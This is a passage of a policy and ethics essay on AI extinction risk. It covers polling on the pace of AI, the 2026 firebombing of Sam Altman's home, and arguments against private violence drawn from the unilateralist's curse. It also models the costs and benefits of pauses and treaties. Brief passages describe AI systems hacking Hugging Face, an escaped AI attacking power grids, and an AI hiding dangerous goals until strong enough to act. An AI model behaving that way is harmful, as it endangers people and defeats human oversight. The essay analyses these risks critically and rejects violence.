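| Fox News, January | 1,005 registered voters | 59 percent: use of AI is moving too quickly | 64 percent | 54 percent |
| CBS News/YouGov, September | 2,051 adults | 55 percent: companies should slow down or stop | 68 percent | 41 percent |
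| Quinnipiac, September | 1,202 adults | 77 percent: companies should slow down or stop until someone can evaluate safety | Not published | Not published |
| AP-NORC, September | 2,140 adults | 64 percent: AI is developing too fast | 76 percent | 54 percent |
| The Economist/YouGov, October | 1,381 registered voters | 71 percent: AI is advancing too quickly | 82 percent | 59 percent |

The wording again affects the answers. Only 12 percent told CBS that companies should stop, but 30 percent told Quinnipiac that companies should stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated. Many people seem to want a condition on development rather than an end to it. None of these questions was about whether the government should force companies to slow down, or what penalties it should use. The answers also don't show that fear of extinction was the reason. CBS News' *Will AI harm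 humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, but that they also worry about jobs.

Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that about eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government. In the same poll, 39 percent said they trust neither party to handle AI well. That distrust is a problem for anyone who thinks elected authorities should decide, but it isn't a reason to let the companies decide. A poll can't replace the decision either, because respondents haven't heard the other side or had to choose between actual laws.

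In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that companies could be close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities might then grow faster than people's capacity to understand or control it. Because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, they asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions that would let people control the speed of the whole industry. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that he would like the companies to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

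This request isn't clearly against the signatories' own interests. A slowdown that binds every company hurts each of them much less than slowing down alone, and it might protect the leading companies from new competitors. But the signatories are asking governments to create a power over their industry, not claiming that power for themselves.

The statement contains no probability and doesn't mention extinction, so someone who puts the risk at 1 percent and someone who puts it at 50 percent could both sign it. The signatories asked for the means to slow AI down but didn't say how much risk would justify using them.

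## Acting alone on one's own estimate

Prosecutors say that early on April 10, 2026, a 20-year-old from Texas threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco, then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down and kill anyone inside. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* alleges that he had come to kill Altman and was carrying a document that called for the killing of AI executives and investors. *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) reports that he had written about "our impending extinction".

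He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. His public defender said that he had publicly advocated peaceful measures against the danger from AI and was in a mental health crisis (Associated Press, 2026). At a hearing in July, she said he had been suffering from acute psychosis (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). If she is right, his case is poor evidence of what a high estimate of extinction risk normally leads people to do.

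Some of the recent violence over AI has little to do with extinction. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* mentions that a few days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 rounds at the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported a datacentre, and left a note reading "no data centers". Fear of extinction may have played a larger part in September, when protesters ransacked an AI lab and left graffiti urging people to burn datacentres (Wilkins, 2026, *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*).

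Whatever the courts decide about the Texan, his alleged reasoning raises a question that a sane person could ask. If someone sincerely believes that AI will probably kill everyone, and the government isn't stopping it, may they use force themselves?

### The argument that a believer must act

Suppose a woman sees a man about to pour poison into a town's reservoir, and the police are an hour away. She may tackle him without asking anyone's permission, and most people would think badly of her if she did nothing. He is liable to force because he is about to kill people, and she is defending them.

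Someone who is 90 percent sure that AI companies are about to kill everyone could claim to be in her position. The developers are creating the threat, and the government has heard the warnings and let them carry on. Even if force had only a one in 100,000 chance of preventing the disaster, it would save about 74,000 lives in expectation. Under the expected-harm rule, that would exceed many of the thresholds philosophers have proposed for killing an innocent person, and the developers aren't innocent bystanders. On this argument, the believer would be obliged to use force, and anyone who professes such an estimate and stays peaceful must be insincere or a coward.

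People who think the risk is small also use this argument to reject high estimates. They say that if believing in a 90 percent risk commits people to violence, something must be wrong with the belief. Yudkowsky mocks this reasoning in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, his essay published after the attack, because whether superintelligence would kill everyone can't depend on what people might do if they believed it would. He is right, but the argument for violence still needs an answer.

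### Where the comparison with the reservoir fails

Defensive force has to be necessary. The woman at the reservoir has no other way to stop the man, but people who fear AI have many lawful options. They can vote, campaign, strike, sue, or give evidence to a legislature, and most Americans already tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay asked what people should do when the law fails to act because the companies have bought too much influence. But a movement that has not yet won is in a very different position from one the government has outlawed. This objection to force would be weaker in a dictatorship that jailed anyone who criticised its AI programme.

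Tackling the man also keeps the poison out of the water, whereas attacking an AI executive would leave the danger in place. Yudkowsky points out that if Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, decided to shut the company down, its owners would replace him. He compares violence to killing puppies because your child may have cancer. Killing puppies doesn't cure cancer, so it makes no difference whether you are 10 or 99.9 percent sure of the diagnosis. This also undermines the claim that developers are liable to such attacks. A person who creates a threat is liable only to force that would help to remove it, and an attack that wouldn't help is closer to revenge than to defence.

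One reader objected that people who consider violence don't think of their targets as puppies, but believe that Altman is speeding up the race or that fear would make others leave the industry. Another pointed out that violence can be less useful than peaceful action without being useless. Both are fair objections to Yudkowsky's wording, but an attack can also do harm by discrediting the people trying to get a law passed.

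The evidence on whether violent protest helps or hurts a cause is only suggestive. One reader who had reviewed the research gave a 90 percent chance that peaceful protests work, an 80 percent chance that violent ones don't, and a 40 percent chance that violent ones backfire. He cited a 2021 meta-analysis by Orazani and colleagues of experiments in which people read news articles about protests. Peaceful protest raised support for the cause by about a quarter of a standard deviation, while violent protest lowered it by 0.04 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Another reader replied that such experiments can't measure intimidation and that journals may be reluctant to publish results in favour of violence. These are good reasons not to treat the numbers as precise, though experiments about protests may also understate how people react to an attempted murder.

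Even a small loss of support could outweigh the benefit an attacker hoped for. Suppose a treaty would cut the risk of extinction by 20 percentage points, and an attack makes the treaty one percentage point less likely. The attack then raises the risk by 0.2 percentage points, over two hundred times the 0.0009-point reduction the attacker expected in the argument for violence. Nobody knows the real figures, but an attacker who counts a tiny chance of success also has to count a small chance of making things worse.

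Both of these reasons could stop applying, since a country might lack lawful means and an attack might work. A third reason hardly depends on the facts about AI. If sincere belief in a catastrophe entitled people to use force, it would entitle everyone who holds such a belief. About 60 million people die every year, and some people think advanced AI could soon prevent most of those deaths. One of them could conclude that Yudkowsky's treaty would kill tens of millions of people each year it lasted, and so that he was entitled to attack Yudkowsky. Others hold equally frightening beliefs about vaccines, abortion or immigration.

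Limiting the rule to people whose beliefs are true would permit the same attacks in practice, because people can only follow it by acting on what they believe to be true. The woman at the reservoir doesn't need such a broad rule, because anyone standing beside her could see the poison, and a court could check afterwards whether it was there. There is no comparable check on an estimate of AI risk, since well-informed people who have seen the same evidence disagree by a factor of a hundred or more.

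### The unilateralist's curse

Disagreement is especially dangerous when any one of many people can act without the others. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which each person can do something that would seriously affect the rest. They all want what is best for everyone, and each acts on her own judgement of whether the act would do good. The paper shows that the act will then happen more often than it should, because it takes only one person to act, and that person will be whoever has the highest opinion of the idea.

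A simple formula gives the size of the problem. Suppose that an act would be harmful, and that each of *n* people independently has a probability *q* of wrongly judging it to be justified. Each refrains with probability 1 − *q*, so they all refrain with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one of them acts is therefore

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

| Chance that each person is wrong (*q*) | 10 people | 100 people | 1,000 people |
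|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 1 percent | 10 percent | 63 percent |
| 1 percent | 10 percent | 63 percent | Over 99.9 percent |
| 10 percent | 65 percent | Over 99.9 percent | Almost certain |

If a hundred people are each 99 percent reliable, it is more likely than not that at least one will commit the harmful act. Reducing that chance to 1 percent would require each person to be about 99.99 percent reliable. Many thousands of people have read the arguments for AI risk, so a rule that lets each of them decide whether to use violence would go wrong even if nearly all of them had excellent judgement.

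The formula assumes that people make their mistakes independently, which isn't quite true of people who read the same books and websites. If their errors were perfectly correlated, the chance that anyone acted would be only 1 percent, though in that case all hundred would act. The real chance is between these two extremes, and for a large and varied group it is probably much closer to the formula's answer.

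In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) connects the problem to the winner's curse in auctions. The winning bidder values the item more highly than everyone else does, which is a sign that she has paid too much. Experienced bidders know this and bid less. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* similarly argues that the unilateralist's curse doesn't affect people who take their own fallibility into account when deciding whether to act alone.

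People who learn that others disagree with them should sometimes adjust their estimates surprisingly far. Suppose a hundred informed people consider a drastic act that beforehand seems equally likely to help or harm. If it would harm, each has a 1 percent chance of wrongly favouring it. If it would help, the reasons are hard to see, so each has only a 10 percent chance of favouring it. One of them favours the act and learns that the other 99 have all decided against it. The probability of this is proportional to 0.01 × 0.99⁹⁹ if the act is harmful and to 0.1 × 0.9⁹⁹ if it is helpful. The first number is about 1,250 times the second, so she should conclude that she is almost certainly wrong, however convincing her reasons seem.

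Many people who think extinction is likely have condemned violence in public and at length, which is evidence against the idea that they secretly agree with a would-be attacker and are only afraid of prison. The attacker therefore has to explain why people who share his estimate think he is wrong about what to do.

Bostrom and his coauthors propose a *principle of conformity*, which tells people in this position to give weight to the group's judgement, for example by acting only if most of the others would. The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that even they concede history doesn't clearly support the principle. Much progress has come from people who ignored what their contemporaries thought. That is a strong objection to making scientists or dissidents conform, but most of them published, preached or refused to obey, which left everyone else free to ignore them.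 Someone who kills a person he thinks is dangerous doesn't leave others that freedom, and he can't undo the killing if he is mistaken.

An attacker could also say, largely correctly, that the AI companies are the real unilateralists. If ten companies each have a 10 percent chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous system is safe, the chance that at least one builds it is 65 percent, and it will probably be the company with the lowest estimate of the risk. This is a good argument for a licensing law, which would take the decision away from the most optimistic company. It would make little sense to respond by also leaving decisions about violence to the most pessimistic member of the public.

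### A company that stops its rivals

Private violence is harder to argue against when it might work. Suppose a company has built an AI that could disable every rival's datacentre at once, and its directors believe that a careless competitor will otherwise build a system that kills everyone. AI safety researchers call this kind of intervention a *pivotal act*. It might well succeed, so Yudkowsky's point that AI development would continue without one executive or company doesn't apply.

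The unilateralist's curse still applies to AI companies. Far fewer companies than private citizens could be in this position, but each could face the decision many times. If five companies each had an independent 1 percent chance per year of wrongly judging such an attack to be justified, the chance that at least one would attack within ten years is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39 percent. One percent may be too low. The directors would have a stake in the decision, since a successful attack would make their company the most powerful organisation in the world, and people who found AI companies often believe that they are more careful than their rivals.

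The directors would also have to trust their AI to attack much of the world's computing while believing that AI of this kind is too dangerous for anyone else to build. If they have solved the alignment problem, they could show governments and competitors how they did it, which might remove much of the danger without any force. If a rival refused to use the method because it was expensive, a government could require it by law. If the directors have not solved the problem, using the AI in this way could cause the disaster they are trying to prevent.

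Even a reliable AI would not give the directors authority over people in other countries, who could not vote them out or check their evidence. If one company may disable its rivals because it estimates they are dangerous, each rival may do the same to it. The temptation to strike first would then be strongest when several companies were close to building superintelligence.

If a rival's AI has escaped and is attacking power grids, a company that used its own AI to help stop the attack would be more like the woman at the reservoir, because everyone can see the attack. The company should still get a government's permission first if there is time to ask. This exception doesn't extend to a company that merely predicts an attack.

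### Are the advocates of a ban consistent?

Prominent people who worry about AI condemned the attack on Altman's home at once. In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, thezvi quotes Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, as saying that no disagreement with Altman could justify it. Yudkowsky wrote that Altman should have nothing to fear except the lawful force that applies to everyone. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay said they had heard secondhand that two campaign groups, Stop AI and PauseAI, had earlier rejected the accused man's open interest in violence.

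Critics doubt that Yudkowsky can consistently reject private violence and also favour airstrikes on datacentres that defy a treaty. In *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?*, a debate held after the attack, Shapira disagreed with John Alioto, an AI engineer who argued that Yudkowsky's remarks about airstrikes were violent rhetoric and had helped create the conditions for the attack. Showing that the remarks contributed to the attack would take evidence that the attacker had read them and taken them as encouragement, and it would not settle whether Yudkowsky's position is consistent.

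A person who believes that extinction is nearly certain can still reject private violence as ineffective without hypocrisy, because states can enforce a worldwide ban and individuals can't.

But if futility were Yudkowsky's only reason for opposing private violence, he would have to accept it wherever it would work. Some readers of *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* were uneasy that it spent much more time on why violence is futile than on why it is wrong. According to one of them, Yudkowsky denied having said that terrorism would be worthwhile if it were practical, and linked to his older essay, *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*. That essay argues that evolution has made people prone to convince themselves that breaking the rules, and often seizing power, would be for everyone's good. Someone who knows this should distrust that conclusion even when the reasoning looks sound. Like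 the curse, this reason doesn't depend on whether AI is dangerous or on how many executives a company can replace.

It does raise a problem for his support for airstrikes, because presidents and generals are human too. He would presumably answer that a treaty doesn't rely on one person's judgement. Governments that distrust one another have to agree on the rules, publish them and warn anyone who is about to break them, so any force used is also the predictable kind he favours.

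One critic of the essay accepts that force under known rules is better than vigilantism, but denies that this distinction matches the one between states and everyone else. In the English Civil War, Parliament fought a king who, in its view, had broken the rules he was supposed to uphold. The critic seems right that a state can use force lawlessly and that a body opposing it can sometimes have the better claim to be upholding the law. But Parliament was an assembly that debated its decisions and relied on more than one person's opinion, so its example doesn't support someone who acts on a private estimate.

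The curse also limits what Yudkowsky's distinction can justify. An airstrike under a treaty that the United States and China had both agreed to enforce would have some protection against it, because neither government could order the strike on its own estimate. A president who bombed a foreign datacentre because he personally put the risk at 90 percent would be using state force, possibly legally under his own country's law, but he would be acting alone in much the same way as the man with the firebomb.

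## How much of the risk coercion would remove

Even if the president's estimate of 90 percent were correct, it wouldn't by itself justify the bombing. If the risk were still 90 percent afterwards, the bombing would have killed the people in the datacentre without making anyone safer. A legislator who puts the risk at only 2 percent could have a much better case for coercion if the law she proposes would cut it to 1 percent.

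Whether coercion is justified depends on the *risk reduction*, which is the probability of disaster without the coercive act minus the probability with it. An estimate of p(doom) only limits how large this reduction can be, because no measure can remove more risk than there is. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, makes a related point when he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the danger depends on how carefully companies train their models and on whether they are willing or required to hold one back when something looks wrong.

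### The calculation

Let p₀ be the probability of disaster without the measure, p₁ the probability with it, D the number of deaths in the disaster, and H the deaths that the measure itself causes. Then

expected deaths averted = (p₀ − p₁) × D − H.

Halving a 2 percent risk of extinction removes one percentage point, which is worth 82 million lives before subtracting H. Harms other than deaths, such as a recession or a loss of privacy, also count against the measure, but someone has to decide how many lives they are worth before they can go into the formula.

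The expected-harm rule is easy to adjust by replacing the whole risk with the risk reduction, but the probability cut-off rule is harder to adjust. Suppose one treaty would lower the risk from 90 to 85 percent and another would lower it from 12 to 1 percent. Both treaties pass a 10 percent cut-off if it applies to the whole risk, but only the second passes if it applies to the reduction. Applying it to the reduction seems better, because people who are coerced can reasonably ask for a decent chance that the coercion will do some good. But this would rule out the first treaty, which would save 410 million lives in expectation.

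The closest published figures to an estimate of this reduction come from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. The panel's median probability of an AI catastrophe that kills at least 820 million people by 2100 was 10 percent if progress is rapid and 2 percent if it is slow. With that difference of 8 percentage points, slow progress would avert about 66 million deaths in expectation.

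This does not estimate what a ban would do. In the panel's slow scenario, AI may have advanced slowly because it was hard to build. A ban would have to hold back AI that is easy to build, while companies and governments still wanted it and some tried to get it in secret. Rapid progress is also not certain without a ban. If rapid and slow progress are equally likely, the risk without a ban is 6 percent, and even a ban that guaranteed slow progress would remove only 4 points, or about 33 million deaths.

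The difference between two medians can also be far from what the typical expert believes. Suppose one expert puts the risk at 2 percent if progress is slow and 4 percent if it is rapid, a second puts it at 9 and 10 percent, and a third at 1 and 30 percent. The medians are 2 and 10 percent, as on the real panel, a difference of 8 points. But the experts think rapid progress adds 2, 1 and 29 points, and the median of those is only 2.

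The institute says that the scenarios only "partially identify" the additional risk, but the speed of progress probably causes part of the gap. Both optimists and pessimists on the panel wrote that faster progress leaves policy and society less time to adapt. An enforced slowdown would give them back some of that time.

### What a six-week delay achieves

A slowdown can set a company back against its competitors and still gain very little time. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling this a very substantial delay, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

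The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that models AI progress, estimated the effect the next day. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's research continues during the delay. Anthropic chose to wait, but a law that imposed the same delay on every company would probably gain about as little time unless it also restricted research.

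Anthropic wanted to use the extra days to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files a thief would need to run a copy. If better security prevented a theft, it could remove much more risk than the delay itself.

Lifland is more optimistic about a waiting period, during which a company may not use a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. Lifland projects that continuing it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. With the legal minimum of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes, the projected delays are about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for white-collar work. These figures are medians of very wide distributions and assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to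 a model.

Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risk very small, and rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Lifland thinks that would take many years of slowdown. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he concludes that the United States probably can't make the risk very small alone.

### Pausing alone and pausing together

The most detailed model of this problem is in *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Gan (2026). In it, two countries, one six months ahead of the other, develop AI from the point where it automates programming to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this takes the leader 18 months. A catastrophe in the model is a disastrous failure or a loss of control, which might not kill anyone, so the probabilities of catastrophe are not probabilities of death.

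| What the countries do | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Both race | 80 percent |
| The leader alone pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29 percent |
| Both pause for 12 months and do safety research | 27 percent |
| Both pause for 24 months and do safety research | 7 percent |
| Both pause for 36 months and do safety research | 2.3 percent |
| The leader alone pauses for 12 months and does no safety research | 71 percent |

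For the first year, pausing alone is almost as good as pausing together. The follower gets most of its progress from copying the leader, so it slows down when the leader stops and takes 12 months to make up its six-month lag. After that, a leader that stays paused alone falls behind, whereas two countries that pause together can stay paused. If the model is right, a government could get most of the benefit of a one-year pause by regulating only its own companies, without using force against another state.

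However, the size of the benefit depends on two assumptions. The first is that a year of safety research at the usual rate cuts all later danger by nearly two-thirds. Gan chose this figure so that a year's pause would lower the risk from one country's AI from 75 to 40 percent, and both percentages are the AI Futures Project's judgements. The model therefore can't be evidence that safety research works this well.

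The second assumption is that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other, for example by some defensive intervention. If the follower instead carries on until it finishes too, the risk is 99 percent in a race, 94 percent after a one-year pause by the leader, and 79 percent after a two-year pause by both. The leader's one-year pause therefore removes 51 percentage points of risk if the assumption holds, but only 5 if it doesn't. Gan calls the numbers a scenario, not an estimate.

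Long pauses also give countries more opportunity to cheat. Chips keep accumulating during a pause, so a secret programme can advance faster the later it starts. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to overtake the paused leader in secret, but after two years it would need fewer than six. The countries then need more inspections to catch cheating in time, and eventually the burden of inspections outweighs what either country gains from the agreement.

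In Gan's main example, the agreement lasts 18.9 months. Halving the cost of inspections extends it to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost means the countries would never sign. If both countries commit to the same safety research, the agreement lasts 25.5 months. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it could overtake so quickly that no agreement would work at the original inspection cost.

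According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project wants a much longer delay, putting off superintelligence until 2040. Gan says the proposal includes a five-year pause from 2035. If these numbers are right, neither that pause nor the three-year one in the table would last unless inspections became much cheaper.

Estimates of the total risk matter indirectly, because they affect how long a voluntary treaty would last. If the leader's unrestrained development carried a 25 percent risk instead of 75 percent, a treaty would be worth so much less to both countries that it would last only a few days at the original cost of inspections. People who think the risk is moderate should therefore also expect less from a voluntary treaty.

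In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when a pause would be in each country's own interest. They assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe and that pausing carries none. Even a selfish country that was sure to win the race would then have only an 85 percent chance of the prize, and a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. Racing would be a bad bet for it if catastrophe were more than about six times as bad as winning is good.

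Roussel and colleagues find four possible situations, depending on how bad each country thinks a catastrophe would be and how far one country leads the other. Both countries may pause whatever the other does, or both may race. The leader may pause while the weaker country races to overtake it. Or both may prefer a joint pause but race because neither trusts the other. Inspections could solve this trust problem, but they would do little if both countries prefer to race. The paper assumes that a pause removes the entire risk, so it shows when a pause might last but not how much risk it would remove.

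Gan's (2026) companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers a regulator that wants to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe from its own country's companies without delaying AI by more than a year. The suggested policy puts all computing power into safety research first and then follows the usual course of development. If safety research is just productive enough for the policy to work, the risk is 8 percent instead of 75 percent. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services, including all the value from the first two years. But no policy can meet both limits if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as the paper's main scenario assumes, and nobody has measured how productive it is.

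### When coercion makes things worse

Coercion can increase the total risk. In Gan's model of two countries, a monthly cap on risk in the leading country lowers the danger from that country's own AI, but raises the total risk from 80 to 97 percent if the follower keeps racing. Forcing companies to do their research with older models, which is similar to but stricter than the waiting period that Lifland likes, raises it to 87 percent. Both rules slow the leader mainly near the end, when the systems are most dangerous, and let a less careful follower catch up. A rule that limits research to 5 percent of computing power throughout and reserves 25 percent for safety lowers the total risk to 41 percent. A legislature that considered only whether a law made its own companies safer could therefore choose one that increases the total risk.

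Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) lists many other ways a pause could backfire. It could drive the work underground or into less cooperative countries. If it exempted national security, it could shift AI from companies to armies, with less openness and a greater risk of a coup. Better chips and algorithms could also accumulate during the pause, making progress explosive once the pause ended.

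A treaty could lead to war if one country accused another of cheating. Suppose the datacentre strike discussed earlier, which carries a 1 percent chance of a war killing a tenth of humanity, would lower the risk of disaster by half a percentage point. The strike would cause 8.2 million deaths in expectation. If the disaster is extinction, it would avert 41 million, five times as many as it causes. If the disaster would itself kill a tenth of humanity, the strike would avert only 4.1 million, half as many as it causes. Anyone who justifies a strike with an estimate of "catastrophe" therefore has to say which kind of disaster the estimate covers.

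Bostrom also worries that the institutions needed to enforce a worldwide ban could become totalitarian. The formula captures this risk poorly because a tyranny might kill few people. But a permanent world tyranny would take control of the future away from nearly everyone alive, which is much of what people fear from permanent disempowerment by AI. Anyone who would count that loss of control to AI as a disaster should also count it as one if the institutions enforcing the ban caused it.

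The danger is greater if nobody knows when the coercion will end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, found that none of eight earlier arms-control and environmental agreements stated criteria for ending the agreement itself. Most only set rules for a single country's withdrawal. Finke recommends that an AI treaty run for a fixed period while a new organisation works out the conditions under which development can safely resume. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a leading AI datacentre. The fixed period would make it harder for a temporary ban to become permanent by neglect, but the withdrawal clause would give a country that wants to race a lawful way out.

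Bostrom's comparison of three kinds of pause suggests a trade-off. A leading company that voluntarily gives up part of its lead does the least collateral damage, since its pause needs no enforcement and ends when a rival catches up. A government moratorium can last longer but does more collateral damage. A worldwide ban leaves the fewest places for the work to move to, but is also the hardest to undo. A voluntary pause may only change who leads, as Anthropic itself has said, according to Downes's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), a commentary on Amodei's earlier essay of the same name.

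### People who die waiting

About 170,000 people die every day, mostly of disease and ageing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He says that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, but still concludes that companies must slow down.

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. In his simplest model, people alive today have 40 years left on average, and a successful superintelligence would give them 1,400 years by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Building it at once gives them a higher life expectancy than never building it if (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, where x is the chance that everyone dies, so x must be below about 97 percent. If superintelligence could extend the remaining 40 years only to 60, the limit would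 be 33 percent.

Most people don't propose to give up superintelligence forever, so Bostrom's results on timing are more relevant. In his basic model, launching at once is best if the risk is 10 percent today and safety research lowers it by a tenth each year. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the best delay is about nine years. When he assumes that safety research speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study, a pause of a few months or years at that stage is often best. He therefore recommends moving quickly until the system is finished.

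The first of these results depends on how many people die during a short delay. Bostrom's model has 2.5 percent of people die each year, but the real figure is about 0.76 percent, or 62 million of 8.2 billion, because most people alive today will die much later. If superintelligence arrives now, at the 10 percent risk that Hubinger named, someone has a 90 percent chance of surviving to enjoy it. If it arrives in a year, when the risk has fallen to 9 percent, that chance is 89 percent at Bostrom's death rate but slightly above 90 percent at the real one. Correcting the death rate therefore makes waiting a year better than not waiting, which reverses the model's advice.

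Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today, and says his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. A critic in the online discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence* expected people to quote it in favour of acceleration anyway. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse a perspective limited to existing people as the whole truth. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström treats the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent. If the existence of future generations matters at all, a longer delay is worth accepting.

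The lost cures still belong in H. Suppose advanced AI would prevent half of all deaths, or 31 million a year. If it would otherwise have arrived safely, a one-year ban would delay the cures by a year, resulting in 31 million deaths. At that rate, the 66 million deaths from the panel's medians would justify only about two years of delay. When the threat is extinction, a five-year pause would result in 155 million deaths but would be worth it if it removed two percentage points of risk. Exempting medical AI, as the draft treaty does, would reduce the number of deaths. A ban uses no force against the sick, so these deaths matter only to the calculation.

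### Necessity, imminence and last resort

A measure that would save many lives may still be unnecessary if a milder one would save nearly as many. Suppose licensing would lower the risk of extinction from 10 percent to 6 percent, a moratorium would lower it to 5 percent, and a moratorium backed by airstrikes would lower it to 4.5 percent. The airstrikes would remove half a percentage point more than the moratorium alone, and only that half point, not the 5.5 points removed by the whole package, can justify the deaths they cause.

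The best-known account of when killing innocent people could be necessary is Michael Walzer's discussion of a "supreme emergency" in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). The danger must be both exceptionally terrible and imminent, and the killing must be a last resort. Early in the Second World War, Britain began bombing German cities to kill and terrorise civilians. Walzer thought this might have been defensible while a Nazi victory seemed close and bombers were Britain's only means of striking at Germany. He condemned the later bombing, which made up most of the campaign, because Britain by then had powerful allies and other ways to fight.

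Extinction is clearly severe enough to justify coercion, but it is harder to say whether it is imminent, since even Hubinger's estimate covers a decade and he considers present models low-risk. On an ordinary reading, the danger he estimates is serious but not yet imminent.

An AI system with dangerous goals might behave well until it was strong enough to succeed, so the danger might not look imminent until it was too late. This is a good reason not to require literal imminence. If astronomers found an asteroid that would hit the Earth in ten years, and only a rocket launched this month could deflect it, a government could surely force the rocket's owner to hand it over now. Imminence usually matters because time allows people to find a milder solution or discover that they were wrong. It matters much less if waiting would lose the last chance to prevent a disaster.

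This "last chance" test is easy to abuse. Governments have often justified preventive wars by saying that it would soon be too late. Nobody can show when the last chance to control AI will pass, the way astronomers can show the last useful launch date. Someone who wants to kill people on these grounds therefore needs evidence about the deadline as well as the danger, and a high p(doom) is evidence only about the danger.

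People disagree about how much warning there will be. The philosopher Toby Ord expects that if progress is gradual, people will see the danger from what existing systems can do. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he thinks this makes an agreement between the United States and China more plausible than most people assume. But if AI began to improve itself very quickly, the leading company could gain the equivalent of years on its rivals before governments could react.

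There have already been some warnings. Downes traces Amodei's call for a slowdown to an incident in which OpenAI's systems hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet. That disaster would be much smaller than extinction, but the threat is near and specific enough to justify compulsory security rules under any sensible reading of imminence.

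Governments can use milder coercion before an emergency. Cities enforce earthquake codes for decades without knowing when the next earthquake will come, and a government can require AI licences in the same way. Preparing early also makes force less likely to be needed later. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wrote that the world currently lacks the technical and governance tools to slow AI deliberately. A government that could have built those tools but chose not to would have a weak case for calling bombing its last resort.

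Last resort requires a state to first try the alternatives with a reasonable chance of success, though not every conceivable one. Before attacking a rival's datacentre, it would at least have to offer a joint pause with inspections. The rival might accept, since in the situation of mutual distrust that Roussel and colleagues describe, it may be racing only because it expects the other side to race. Lifland's plan largely follows this order. He wants the United States to pause its own AI research as soon as possible and negotiate with China, and to try to slow China down only if the talks fail and the Chinese government seems determined to race whatever happens.

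## Three answers compared: any plausible estimate, expert consensus, or none

Lifland's plan depends on how governments respond at each step. Many people want a simpler rule that bases the decision directly on an estimate of the risk. Some think any plausible estimate justifies coercion because so much is at stake. Others would rely on expert consensus, and still others think no estimate could be enough.

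### Any plausible estimate

The argument for acting on any plausible estimate has three premises:

1. Human extinction is so bad that any plausible chance of it outweighs the constraint on coercion.
2. There is a plausible chance that AI will cause human extinction.
3. Coercion would make extinction less likely.

Someone who accepts all three doesn't have to decide whether the superforecasters or the summit attendees are right, since nearly all the published figures are plausible enough.

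An online essay, *On extinction risk over time and AI*, comes close to this position. It argues that a society that accepts one risk of extinction for some benefit will accept the next for the same reason, until extinction is almost certain. It concludes that we have to refuse now, because people can keep postponing a promised refusal. The essay compares continuing to accept such risks to playing Russian roulette a hundred times for a million dollars a round.

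The risks add up to near certainty only if they don't shrink. If one AI model carried a 1 percent risk and each later model carried half the risk of the one before, the total would never exceed 2 percent. A reader of the essay also pointed out that an AI company may expect success to make the world safe for good, so nobody has to take the risk again. The argument therefore supports a limit on the total risk, which could be well above zero. The essay makes exceptions for AI that lowers the overall risk of extinction and for cases where the alternative is worse than extinction.

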